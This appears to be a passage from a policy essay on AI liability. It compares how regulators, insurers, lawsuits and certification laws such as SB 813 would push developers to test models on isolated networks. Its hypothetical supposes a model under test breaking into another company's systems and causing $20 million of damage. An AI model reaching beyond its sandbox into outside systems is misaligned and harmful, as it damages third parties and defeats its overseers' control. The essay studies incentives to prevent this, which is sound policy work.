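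A standards committee could then require developers to test models on disconnected networks, and an insurer could make compliance a condition of covering intrusions. If a developer still tested on a connected network and its model broke into another company's systems, the victim's lawyer could show the jury both the written standard and the earlier warning.

The report is more likely to have an effect if several bodies can act on it. If a regulator, an insurer and the threat of a lawsuit each had an independent 40% chance of persuading a developer to isolate, the chance that at least one would succeed would be about 78%.

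### A certificate that ends the case

Suppose instead that the state has passed a law like the first version of SB 813. The certifier bases its criteria on the developers' existing policies, none of which mentions isolation, so all five developers honestly earn certificates.

One developer's test then breaches a company's systems and causes $20 million of damage. The company sues, but the developer produces its certificate and the judge dismisses the case before discovery. The company's lawyers therefore never read what the engineers wrote about isolation, and the case doesn't reach a jury that could compare the $50 million cost of isolation with the $108 million a year it would save.

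The insurer loses interest too, because it has few liability claims to pay when victims can't sue the developer. Only the regulator is left, so the chance that somebody persuades the developer to isolate falls from 78% to 40%. If the regulator also accepts the certificate as proof of adequate care, the chance falls to zero.

Ball's narrower shield would not have ended this case, because the developer's own test caused the damage and no customer misused the model. A rebuttable presumption would probably also have let the case continue. The company's lawyers could have demanded the developer's records and tried to prove that the criteria were too weak because they did not require isolation.
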